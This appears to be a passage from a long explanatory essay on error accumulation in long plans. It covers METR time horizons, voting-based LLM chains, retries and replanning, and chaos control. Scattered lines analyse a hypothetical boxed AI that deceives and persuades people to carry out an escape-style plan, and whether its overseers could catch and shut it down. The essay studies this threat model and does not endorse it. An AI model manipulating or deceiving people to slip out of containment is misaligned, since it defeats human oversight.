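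The results don't contradict Hamilton's falling hazard rate. Every step of the running sum is equally difficult, so there are no easy tasks to flatten the curve, and the main score gives no credit for correcting a mistake. The models tested were also from 2025.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested a different approach to accumulating errors on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had managed five or six disks before their success rate collapsed.

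Meyerson and colleagues split the puzzle into single moves and gave each to a fresh copy of gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model. Each copy received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. Several copies answered the same question, and the system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from a copy whose reasoning had gone wrong.

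If a single answer is right with probability p and the winner needs a lead of d votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

assuming independent errors and, as the worst case, that all the wrong votes go to the same answer. A model that errs once in a thousand moves has practically no chance of making a million moves correctly without voting. With a lead of two votes, its chance of a perfect run is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. The actual system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

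Shared errors were the main threat. Many copies made the same mistake at some positions, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Meyerson and colleagues compared the first two votes on each move and found that both were wrong more often than expected by chance. Discarding suspect answers removed some of these paired errors, and the researchers think this step may have been essential to the result.

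A long chain can therefore work if its steps are small and each fresh copy has all the information it needs. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and the disks always moved according to the rules. In the tone-of-voice story, an AI could guard against its own slips by using voting to choose its remark, but voting wouldn't make the listener's response any more certain.

### The latest measurements

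Horizons have grown quickly since Ord wrote. METR's earlier data showed them doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR (2026) confirmed this with a larger set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's newest results, which include tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. If the shape of the curve stays the same, doubling T also doubles the length of task an agent can complete at any other success rate.

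Individual horizon estimates are less certain than the trend. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The older task set had too few long tasks to measure such a model well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published nine days after the November report, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

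Results on other kinds of work are weaker. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The newest models came closer to METR's standard than those of a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

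*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares expected horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the expected horizons from other benchmark scores instead of using METR measurements, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Still, the comparison is a reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of ordinary office work.

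### Software doesn't resist

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. An agent can often run its code, read the error message and try something else. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only given the earlier attempts. An agent that completes such a task has followed a closed-loop plan. Its success is poor evidence that it could have predicted the whole sequence of repairs in advance.

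Ord noted that the tasks also involve no other agents and few limits on resources. A bug doesn't move while the agent looks for it, and a failed attempt doesn't make the next one harder. But the engineer in the first section who grew suspicious of the boxed AI could warn her colleagues, restrict its access or shut it down. The hazard rate might rise with every attempt for a planner that depends on people, even if it falls on software tasks.

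People can be more forgiving than computers, though. One wrong character can stop a program from running, but a listener may overlook a clumsy sentence or a small contradiction. If one person refuses, the planner may also be able to approach someone else. Without data on tasks in which people can notice and respond, nobody can convert a time horizon measured on software tasks into the odds that a plan will succeed when it depends on persuading people.

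## How retries, alternative routes and replanning restore the odds

The odds of one in six million for Oakland's 70 clearances, at 80% each, assume that the agency asks for each clearance once and gives up at the first refusal. Pressman and Wildavsky had only multiplied the probabilities together. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, also used probability theory but reached a much more hopeful answer by adding the rule for alternatives, where one success out of several is enough, and by allowing one approval to change the odds of the next. Her version also supported practical tactics, including persistence, packaging clearances together, creating bandwagons and reducing the policy.

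Some invented numbers show what these tactics could achieve. A programme that needs ten independent approvals, each with an 80% chance, gets all of them about 11% of the time. If its managers scale the policy back so that it needs only five, the odds rise to 33%. Packaging all ten into a single decision with a 50% chance would improve the odds further. In a bandwagon where the first official has a 20% chance of refusing, and every approval halves the next official's chance of refusing, all ten agree 65% of the time.

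Persistence means asking again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try at an approval has an 80% chance of success, three independent tries raise the chance of getting it to 99.2%. The chance of getting all ten approvals then rises from 11% to 92%, and the chance of getting all 70 in Oakland rises from one in six million to 57%.

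These retries take little extra work, because most steps succeed the first time. The managers may need up to 30 tries to get ten approvals, but on average they will make fewer than 13. Longer chains don't need many more tries per step. When each try has a 0.8 chance of success, every additional try makes a step five times less likely to fail, so a chain of 50 steps with up to four tries each has the same 92% chance of success as a chain of ten steps with up to three.

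Alexander, who found no evidence for Pressman and Wildavsky's probabilities, also tested how much their result depended on their assumptions. He concluded that their model fits only one special case of how policies are carried out. The lack of evidence also limits Bowen's optimism, since nobody has measured how often a second request succeeds after the first fails. Alexander suggested that success may even require organisations to depend on each other. If he is right, involving another organisation could sometimes improve the odds, whereas in Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic it always lowers them. Hupe reported in *The thesis of incongruent implementation* (2011) that policy makers still commonly believed that more links make success less likely, but that researchers had hardly investigated the idea since Bowen's critique.

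### Where to put the backups

A planner with spare resources can prepare several complete plans or several ways of doing each step. Suppose a journey has ten steps that each work 90% of the time. One itinerary succeeds with probability 0.35. If the traveller prepares three itineraries that have nothing in common, at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − 0.35)³, or about 0.72. If she instead prepares three options for every step, each step works with probability 0.999 and the whole journey with probability 0.99.

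A traveller could prepare three separate ten-step itineraries, or one ten-step trip with three options at every step. Both arrangements use thirty parts, but a single failure ruins a separate itinerary, even if its other nine steps would have worked. Three options at every step can be combined into 59,049 different routes, and the traveller needs only one of them to work.

Backups at each step require the parts to fit together, though. A traveller can't change from a coach to a train at a junction where the coach doesn't stop. She also has to notice that an option has failed while she still has time to use another. Complete backups can work without either requirement. Someone who needs to get a letter through a dangerous region can send copies with three couriers by three roads, and none of the couriers has to know what happened to the others.

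### When one fault defeats every try

The formula for k tries assumes that the tries are independent, but whatever caused the first to fail is often still present for the second. An official who has no legal power to approve a project will refuse however many times the managers ask. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several attempts or backups.

Suppose 5% of steps are impossible, and a try at any other step succeeds 80% of the time. The table gives the odds of completing ten steps.

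| Tries allowed at each step | All steps possible | 5% of steps impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.60 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.60 |

If each of a plan's ten steps has an independent 5% chance of being impossible, retrying can't raise the plan's chance of success above 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Impossible steps make little difference when each step gets only one try, because the plan would probably fail anyway, but they become the main cause of failure as the number of tries grows.

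Each failed try also makes it more likely that the step is impossible. Before the first try, the managers should put the chance that a given step is impossible at 5%. That chance rises to 21% after one failure and 87% after three, by which point they should look for another way to do the step. If they have a second method for every step, with an independent 5% risk of being impossible, three tries at each method give them a 97% chance of completing all ten steps, compared with 60% for six tries at one method.

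The second method helps this much only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Spare aircraft are less useful when they all have to fly through the same dust, as the helicopters of Operation Eagle Claw did in 1980 on their way to rescue American hostages in Iran. One attempt can also directly affect the next, as when a failed deception puts people on their guard.

### Observing before acting again

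Retries and alternative routes are most useful to a planner who can see what has happened so far. The standard mathematical description of such planning is the Markov decision process. It lists the situations a planner could be in, called states, and the actions available in each. For every state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state, and usually a cost or reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the planner got there.

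*Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) defines a solution to such a process as a policy, which assigns an action to every state. A policy is therefore a closed-loop plan that covers every situation in the model.

Suppose the traveller can take either a coach that reaches the city before her interview on 75% of days or a perfectly reliable train to a junction. From the junction, a connecting train runs on 60% of days and is always on time when it runs. A taxi from there is on time on 65% of days, whether or not the connecting train runs. She has time to try either the connecting train or the taxi, but not both.

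If she has to choose her whole route before leaving home, she should take the coach, which has a 75% chance of getting her there on time. Going through the junction gives her a 60% chance by connecting train or 65% by taxi. But if she can check the departure board at the junction before choosing, she can take the connecting train when it is running and a taxi when it isn't. Her chance of being on time is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.65, or 86%. She should now start by taking the train to the junction, even though both fixed plans that begin that way are worse than the coach.

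To find the best policy, she works backwards from the end of the journey. She first finds the best action for each thing the board might show, then uses those results to decide how good it is to be at the junction. In general, if V(s) is the best possible chance of reaching the goal from state s, then

V(s) = the highest value, over all available actions a, of Σ P(s′ given s and a) × V(s′)

where the sum runs over every state s′ that could come next. V is 1 at the goal and 0 at a dead end, a situation from which the goal can no longer be reached, whatever the planner does.

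Pineda and Zilberstein use a version of this equation that minimises the expected cost of reaching the goal, and assume that some policy is certain to reach it. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) point out in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* that dead ends are often unavoidable when actions can fail or resources are limited. In those cases, an important aim is to find the policy most likely to reach the goal.

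The equation is simple, but the number of states can make it impractical to solve. A problem described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states, and one described by 40 has about a trillion. A planner that tries to prepare for every state may run out of time before choosing its first action.

### A replanner wins the 2004 competition

*The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) describes the 2004 contest, the first in this competition for planning programs to include problems with chance outcomes. A server gave each program the current state, received an action, chose the result at random and sent back the new state. The organisers used this method rather than asking for written plans, partly because a single sequence of actions might not be enough. Each program faced 20 problems and had 15 minutes per problem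 to make 30 attempts.

Most of the ten entries used methods based on Markov decision processes. The winner, *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007), used a much cruder method. It first rewrote the problem as if every action always had its most likely result. It then used FF, a fast planner for problems without chance, to find a complete sequence of actions that reached the goal. It followed that sequence until something unexpected happened, then made a new plan from its current state.

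FF-Replan did very well in Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange blocks into towers and a block slips onto the table a quarter of the time. It also did well in Boxworld, a delivery problem in which a truck ends up in the wrong city on 20% of its trips. The two made up 14 of the 20 problems. FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 attempts on 12 of those 14, and seems to have failed the other two because FF took too long to find a plan. Many of its more sophisticated rivals failed every attempt at most of these problems.

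In both worlds an accident delays the program but leaves the goal within reach, since the program can pick up the block again or drive the truck back. Younes and colleagues said the program won mainly because many of their problems were ordinary planning puzzles with some noise added. Yoon and colleagues agreed that most of the problems didn't test the real difficulties of planning under uncertainty, and wrote that they hoped other researchers would soon beat their program.

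In one of the remaining problems, which involved travel, each action had only a very small chance of taking effect, so the program had to keep repeating it. FF-Replan planned only for the most likely result, which was always that nothing happened, so it found no plan and failed all 30 attempts. Yoon and colleagues later built a version that could choose any possible result of an action to plan around. Because this version assumed the action would work, badly overestimating the odds, it tried again after each failure and succeeded in all 30 attempts.

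The second version also beat every entrant on the problems from the 2006 competition, although it wasn't an official entry. It had the highest success rate on five of the nine kinds of problem and the second highest on the other four. But its routes could be wasteful, and in Blocksworld it used about twice as many actions as a rival that solved every problem.

### When replanning comes too late

FF-Replan's results on two versions of a driving problem show the weakness of planning as if nothing will go wrong. A car has to reach its destination by one of two routes, and it may get a flat tyre on any stretch of road. Only one route has spare tyres along the way. In the first version, the driver can call for roadside assistance at a cost, and FF-Replan arrived in all 30 attempts. In the second, a flat tyre with no spare strands the car. FF-Replan arrived in seven of 30 attempts, while one of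 its rivals arrived in all 30. Because FF-Replan's plans assumed that no tyre would go flat, it had no reason to prefer the route with spares.

Younes and colleagues had designed another problem to defeat this approach. In their exploding version of Blocksworld, every block starts armed. Each time the program puts down an armed block, there is a 30% chance that it explodes and destroys whatever is underneath. A block that has exploded is safe to use. The usual way to solve Blocksworld is to put all the blocks on the table before building the towers, but after seven blocks there is a 92% chance that the table has been destroyed.

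A careful planner can first detonate the blocks on top of other blocks that it doesn't need. The best policy for the competition's problem still includes two moves that each carry a 30% risk of failure, so it succeeds 49% of the time. The two versions of FF-Replan succeeded in three and five of their 30 attempts. Every other program failed every time, including those that reasoned explicitly about probabilities. A planner that represents the danger correctly can therefore still fail because the calculation is too hard.

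In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiebaux (2007) worked out which problems put replanners at a disadvantage and called them "probabilistically interesting". A blog post about the paper, titled *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), explains the conditions informally. There must be more than one path to the goal, and the planner's choices must affect which path it takes. One action must also make a dead end more likely than another action does, while both still have some chance of success. If every action carries the same risk of a dead end, planning ahead can't reduce it. If the riskier action could never lead to the goal, even a planner that ignores probabilities would have no reason to choose it.

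Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. If he calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. If he climbs down without it, there is a 40% chance that he falls and breaks his neck. A program that assumes the most likely result treats the climb as safe and chooses it because it is the shorter plan. Replanning doesn't help because the only unexpected outcome is a fatal fall.

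Little and Thiebaux also considered a program that looks for the most probable sequence of events leading to the goal. It makes the right choice on the roof, because calling for help is certain to work and climbing succeeds only 60% of the time. But it can choose wrongly in other problems. Suppose one action reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. A second action leads to one of ten equally likely states, and from each of them one more step is certain to reach the goal. No single sequence that starts with the second action has more than a 10% chance, so the program chooses the first action, even though the second would have succeeded every time.

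Choosing the most probable chain is therefore different from choosing the action most likely to succeed. The program that compares chains undervalues an action that leaves many ways to reach the goal, because it counts only one of them.

### Preparing for surprises in advance

Replanning has drawbacks even where there are no dead ends. Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux list the processing power it takes, reduced safety and lost opportunities in *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial that uses a planetary rover as its example. They also see problems with the alternatives, since conservative plans waste resources and plans with a branch for every contingency are very difficult to make.

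RFF, the program that won the competition in 2008, prepared some branches before it started acting. Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter explain in *RFF* that it first made a single plan, as FF-Replan did, by assuming the most likely result of every action. It then looked for states that the actions could lead to but the plan didn't cover, and made a new plan from each. These new plans could also go wrong, so it repeated the process.

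RFF added branches to its plan until the estimated chance of reaching a state with no planned action fell below a chosen threshold. To estimate this chance, it simulated many runs from the starting state, drawing the result of each action at random using the true probabilities. The estimate was the share of runs that reached such a state.

Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of going as expected. The original plan doesn't cover what happens in 65% of simulated runs. If RFF adds a branch for every possible first surprise, and each branch leads straight back to the original plan, only the 26% of runs with two or more surprises remain uncovered. Branches for a second surprise reduce this to 7%, and branches for a third to about 1%. With a threshold of 10%, RFF would stop after the second round.

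The branches often lead back to the original plan. Planning all the way to the goal from each unexpected state would repeat a lot of work, so Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues developed versions of RFF that aim for states the plan already covers. Similarly, a traveller who gets off at the wrong station can find a way back to her route and then follow the rest of her original plan.

RFF's estimate measures how likely the program is to need a new plan, not how likely it is to miss the goal, because a run that leaves the plan may still succeed after replanning. The 2008 version also had no way to handle dead ends. Detailed instructions for every stage of the climb could still leave the man on the roof with a 40% chance of dying.

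Pineda and Zilberstein's planner instead separates each action's possible results into normal outcomes and exceptions, prepares for a fixed number of exceptions, and replans if more occur. FF-Replan's original method is the extreme case, with one normal outcome per action and no preparation for exceptions. In their experiments, allowing more normal outcomes or preparing for a few exceptions could each improve on that method.

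A little lookahead can also help a planner avoid dead ends. Yoon and colleagues tried a version of FF-Replan that simulated each available action many times before choosing one, using the ordinary program to simulate the rest of each run. It did significantly better on the exploding blocks of the 2006 competition. On the roof, a few dozen simulated climbs would probably reveal the danger.

### Detailed plans as drafts

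Each plan FF-Replan made was a precise causal chain, specifying every action and its expected result all the way to the goal. The program as a whole was closed-loop, because it replaced a plan as soon as the plan no longer matched what had happened. It could assume that every action would have its expected result and still do well, as long as its mistakes were reversible.

The level of detail in a plan is weak evidence of how fragile the planner's strategy is. A traveller's minute-by-minute itinerary doesn't show whether she could cope if the first train were late. That depends on whether she checks the boards, what other routes she could take, and which of her steps she can't undo.

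Detail can even make a plan easier to revise. FF-Replan could detect an unexpected outcome because its plan specified what should happen after each action. A traveller who expects to pass a certain town at 1:15 finds out early if she is on the wrong train, while one who only intends to head north may not notice for an hour. By working out the later steps, she can also spot a dead end in advance, such as a last train that leaves before she could get to the station.

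A planner puts itself at risk when it gives up its alternatives to follow a draft plan. The traveller would do this if she spent her taxi money on a non-refundable ticket for the train that leaves six minutes after she arrives.

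## How small errors grow in physical systems, and when they can be steered

In the 2004 planning competition, the server told each program exactly what state it was in. Planners outside such contests have to measure their situation, and every measurement has some error. The error often does little harm. A clock that gains a second a day is a minute fast after 60 days, and a clock a thousand times more accurate takes a thousand times as long to gain a minute.

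In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Such a system follows fixed rules and its motion stays within bounds, but two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different ones. The Lyapunov time, T, is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. After a time t, the error is therefore

error = initial error × e^(t/T)

A forecast remains useful until its error reaches the largest value the forecaster can tolerate. Putting that value on the left and solving for t gives the horizon:

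t = T × ln(tolerable error ÷ initial error)

Because of the logarithm, each extra day of forecast requires a larger gain in accuracy than the last. If errors double every day, T is about 1.44 days, and measuring ten times more accurately extends the forecast by 3.3 days. Another 3.3 days requires measuring ten times more accurately again. The formula applies only while the error is small, because an error can't grow beyond the system's whole range of motion.

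### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Consider a simplified pinball table on which a ball bounces without friction between three round discs. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. Suppose the ball approaches a disc slightly to one side of its expected path, by a distance d. Because the disc is curved, the ball meets a surface tilted by at least d/R from the expected angle. The bounce doubles that difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least 2d/R. By the time it has crossed the gap, it is off course by at least

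d × 2L/R = 5d

An error of one micrometre grows to 3 mm after five collisions and to more than a centimetre after six. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately extends the prediction by only about four collisions, since ln(1000)/ln(5) is 4.3. Even with an initial error the width of an atom, the ball would be 2.4 cm off course after 12 collisions and could miss a disc it should have hit in the centre. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the geometry is already easy to calculate.

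Professional players catch the ball on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, rather than trying to predict these bounces. The limit of about 12 collisions is therefore a poor guide to how many points a good player can score.

### Lorenz's two results

In 1963 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a very simple model of air moving as it is heated from below. It has three variables, whose rates of change are

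dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = rx − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − bz

where σ, r and b are fixed numbers. When Lorenz solved the equations on an early computer, he found chaos. The point (x, y, z) traces a shape like a butterfly's two wings. It loops around one wing for a while, then crosses to the other at irregular intervals. The famous butterfly came later. According to *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics* (2022), Lorenz asked in a 1972 talk whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

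In the 1963 model, a better measurement always gives a longer forecast, although each improvement is harder to achieve than the last. In 1969, Lorenz reached a more pessimistic result using a simplified model of turbulence, with motions of many sizes, in which errors grow faster at small scales and then spread to larger ones. Measuring the air in finer detail confines the error to smaller motions, where it grows even faster.

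An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a limit. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones and three days to reach the medium-sized systems from the next scale down, with each further stage taking 60% as long as the one above it. Each additional scale that a forecaster measures perfectly adds one stage to the forecast horizon, which grows from 5 days to 8, then 9.8, then 10.9. However many scales she adds, the horizon never reaches 12.5 days.

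People use "butterfly effect" for both results. Researchers who study the limits of weather forecasting often reserve it for the second, in which tiny errors grow so fast that better measurement eventually stops helping. The rest of this section uses the term in that sense.

### How far ahead weather can be forecast

The usual estimate is that detailed weather forecasts are impossible beyond about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this estimate to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Lorenz's 1969 model lacked some processes important in the real atmosphere, so it is more useful for showing how a limit could arise than for estimating it. More recent simulations have put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes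 and more than 20 in the tropics.

Selz and Craig studied the limit of weather prediction in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), using ICON, a weather model that solves the equations of physics. They ran it several times from starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the uncertainty in today's measurements. In the most detailed version, the differences between the runs (measured by the energy of the winds) grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where there were storms and heavy rain. The differences then spread outwards, and after about two days they were doubling roughly once a day.

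Selz and Craig also varied the size of the initial error in coarser versions of ICON. Reducing it to about a tenth of today's level steadily lengthened the forecast horizon, as the horizon formula predicts. Further reductions helped less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much error a user will accept.

The butterfly effect isn't yet the main limit on weather forecasts, so better measurements and better models can still improve them. Many of the newest models use AI trained on about 40 years of past weather. An early success, Google DeepMind's *GraphCast* (2022), produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute and beat the most accurate conventional system of its kind on 90% of 1,380 measures.

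GraphCast's forecasts also improved the prediction of severe events, including tropical cyclones such as hurricanes. Better warning of a hurricane could greatly help a town decide whether to evacuate. But the forecasts extend only up to ten days, so they don't test the two-week limit.

### Accurate models without a butterfly effect

AI weather models forecast well even though they don't reproduce the butterfly effect. In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) introduced tiny initial errors into the AI model Pangu-Weather. The errors grew more slowly at first than they do in physics-based models, which implied that better measurement could extend forecasts indefinitely. When the errors were as large as today's initial errors, Pangu-Weather broadly agreed with the physics-based models.

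In 2026 Selz and Craig tested six AI models and found none that reproduced the butterfly effect consistently. In some, errors grew quickly at first, but this growth came from numerical noise. In two of those models it disappeared when the researchers used an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) tested four recent models and concluded that future ones need better physical constraints.

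*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models are accurate partly because they miss the butterfly effect. Their training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the air. A model can learn how those motions affect large-scale weather on average without reproducing how quickly errors grow in them.

Pangu-Weather has separate versions that advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each version on its own, the 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for 2.0 days. They counted a forecast as useful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather was at least 0.6. Tiny errors grew slowly in the 24-hour version and fast in the one-hour version.

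They found the same trade-off in a version of Lorenz-96, a later model by Lorenz, with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained on only the slow variables, at longer time steps, predicted them about seven times better than models trained on all the variables.

A planner that wants a rough forecast may therefore do better with a model that ignores fine detail. The same model would be a poor guide for changing the weather with a butterfly-sized push, because it would misjudge how fast the push's effect grows.

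### Forecasts fitted to a known outcome

Vonich and Hakim asked whether GraphCast could have forecast further ahead from a better starting state. For 732 start times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the period they were matching. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average. In 61 cases fitted over 32 days, forecasts of the pressure pattern at mid-height in the atmosphere remained useful for 27.5 days, by the same 0.6 criterion.

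Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting state required knowing the next month's weather. Similarly, someone with a recording of 20 pinball bounces could work out a launch position that reproduces them, but this wouldn't help her predict the next ball. Vonich and Hakim say they have no method for finding such states in real time.

Vonich and Hakim's result matters for the two-week limit because, if the limit were absolute, no starting state should give a useful forecast of the real atmosphere for 27 days. They suggested that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather less than the standard view assumes.

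However, the adjusted starting states might also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim used the same states in Pangu-Weather, four-day forecast errors fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Converting the data for a different model could have caused some of this gap.

A follow-up made the original interpretation less certain. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast to fit each known outcome. This reduced its ten-day error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting only the starting state. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show whether the original error was in the measurements or the model.

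They then repeated the fitting but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With the model unchanged, the new starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% before. For Pangu-Weather, the reduction rose from 14% to 21%. Much of the original gain was therefore probably specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer natural limit, and don't know at what point meaningful correction becomes overfitting.

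For a planner who has to act before the outcome is known, the relevant figure is the roughly nine days of useful forecasts. The 27.5-day figure suggests that forecasts may have room to improve, but it doesn't show how.

### Small pushes with large effects

The sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to predict can also make it possible to steer with small adjustments. Ott (2006), in *Controlling Chaos*, gives the example of a NASA probe that reached a comet in 1985. When NASA started planning the visit in 1982, it wanted to avoid the cost of a new launch, so it used an old probe that was already in space with a little fuel left. Because the probe's motion under the gravity of the Earth and Moon was chaotic, small changes of course were enough to send it on a complicated path close to the Moon and then halfway across the solar system.

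A spacecraft is unusually well suited to steering by small pushes because engineers can calculate gravity very accurately and little else disturbs the craft. Where other disturbances are common, they have large effects too, so the controller has to keep measuring and correcting.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to do this. Their method uses unstable periodic orbits, paths that a system would repeat forever if it were exactly on them but leaves after the slightest disturbance. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many of these orbits and keeps passing close to them. The method has five steps:

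1. Record the system's motion, find some of its unstable periodic orbits and choose the most useful one.
2. Use the recordings to estimate how fast and in which direction the system moves away from that orbit, and how a small change in some control, such as a valve, shifts the orbit.
3. Wait until the system happens to come close to the orbit.
4. Adjust the control just enough to put the system on a path that leads back to the orbit.
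5. Measure again on the next pass and make another small adjustment.

The arithmetic is simple if the system can drift away in only one direction. Let d be its distance from the orbit on one pass, λ the factor by which that distance grows by the next pass, and c the effect of one unit of control. With an adjustment u, the next distance is

next d = λd + cu

and choosing u = −λd/c makes it zero. Suppose λ is 3, c is 1 and d is 0.01. Without control, the distance would grow to 2.43 after five passes, if the growth continued at that rate. An adjustment of −0.03 now cancels it. If random disturbances then push the system 0.001 off the orbit, the next adjustment needs to be only −0.003. A controller that corrects errors early can therefore use very small pushes.

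Using only small adjustments can mean a long wait, because control can't begin until the system comes close enough to the orbit. When the largest allowed adjustment is already small, halving it makes the average wait two to three times as long. Strong noise can also knock the system away from the orbit, and the controller must then wait for it to return.

Ott and colleagues could estimate everything they needed from measurements near one orbit, without equations for the whole system or a long forecast. But their method only lets a controller choose among orbits the system already has. According to Ott, researchers have used it on mechanical devices, lasers, chemical reactions and heart tissue.

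Another method aims only to keep the system away from an unwanted state. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) tested it on Lorenz's 1963 model, with random disturbances of up to 0.080 and corrections limited to 0.055. The smaller corrections were enough because the controller only had to keep the system where it could still avoid the unwanted state, rather than cancel each disturbance.

### Staying on one wing

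Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to keep the same model on one wing of the butterfly. Left alone, it crosses to the other wing after about 2.3 loops on average. Their controller received noisy measurements every eight time steps, or about nine times per loop. It couldn't observe the simulated system's true state, so it combined these measurements with earlier forecasts to make three slightly different estimates of it.

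The controller ran a forecast from each estimate, typically about four loops ahead. If none of the forecasts crossed to the other wing, it did nothing. If at least one did, the controller compared that forecast with one that stayed, and used the difference to choose the direction of a small push. It pushed at each of the next seven steps, then took a new measurement and started again.

Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 experiments at each setting, and counted a run as successful if the system stayed on one wing for 8,000 steps, or more than 100 loops. These are the results for four-loop forecasts when the controller measured and pushed all three variables:

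| Size of each push | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 21 |

A push of 0.05 is about a twentieth of the distance the uncontrolled system moves in one step, and less than 4% of the typical measurement error. Larger pushes often did worse. The controller's success rates were very low when its forecasts covered less than 2.5 loops, and pushes in random directions were ineffective.

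Control also required repeated pushes. Some didn't prevent the crossing that had prompted them, but when Miyoshi and Sun left out these apparently failed pushes, control with small pushes became much less successful. This suggests that their effects added up. The AI in the tone-of-voice story gets only one push.

The controller had an important advantage in the experiment because its forecasts used the same equations as the system it controlled. No one has a perfect model of the atmosphere, which also has vastly more than three variables. *Can We Control the Weather?* (ThatsMaths, 2022), a commentary on the experiment, judged that we are still far from being able to deflect hurricanes.

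Later experiments applied the same approach to harder problems or improved the controller. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used small pushes to prevent extreme events in a larger system, with measurements that were incomplete as well as noisy. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) returned to the 1963 model with a different way of calculating the pushes. The new method worked without artificially widening the spread of its forecasts, which Miyoshi and Sun's method had required in its tests.

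*Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) changed the forces acting on an eight-variable Lorenz-96 system, which altered the range of states the system moved through. A controller then brought the system back close to its original range, without having to keep it on any particular path.

These tests show that small pushes can work under the right conditions, but they all used simple simulated systems, so they don't show that anyone could meet those conditions in the atmosphere. A controller would need frequent measurements, a model good enough to give warning, and the ability to act again before the errors grew too large.

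### Paths, statistics and control

A farmer who wants to harvest on a dry day needs to know how the weather will develop. The horizon formula describes one limit on how far ahead she can predict it, and the butterfly effect may impose another.

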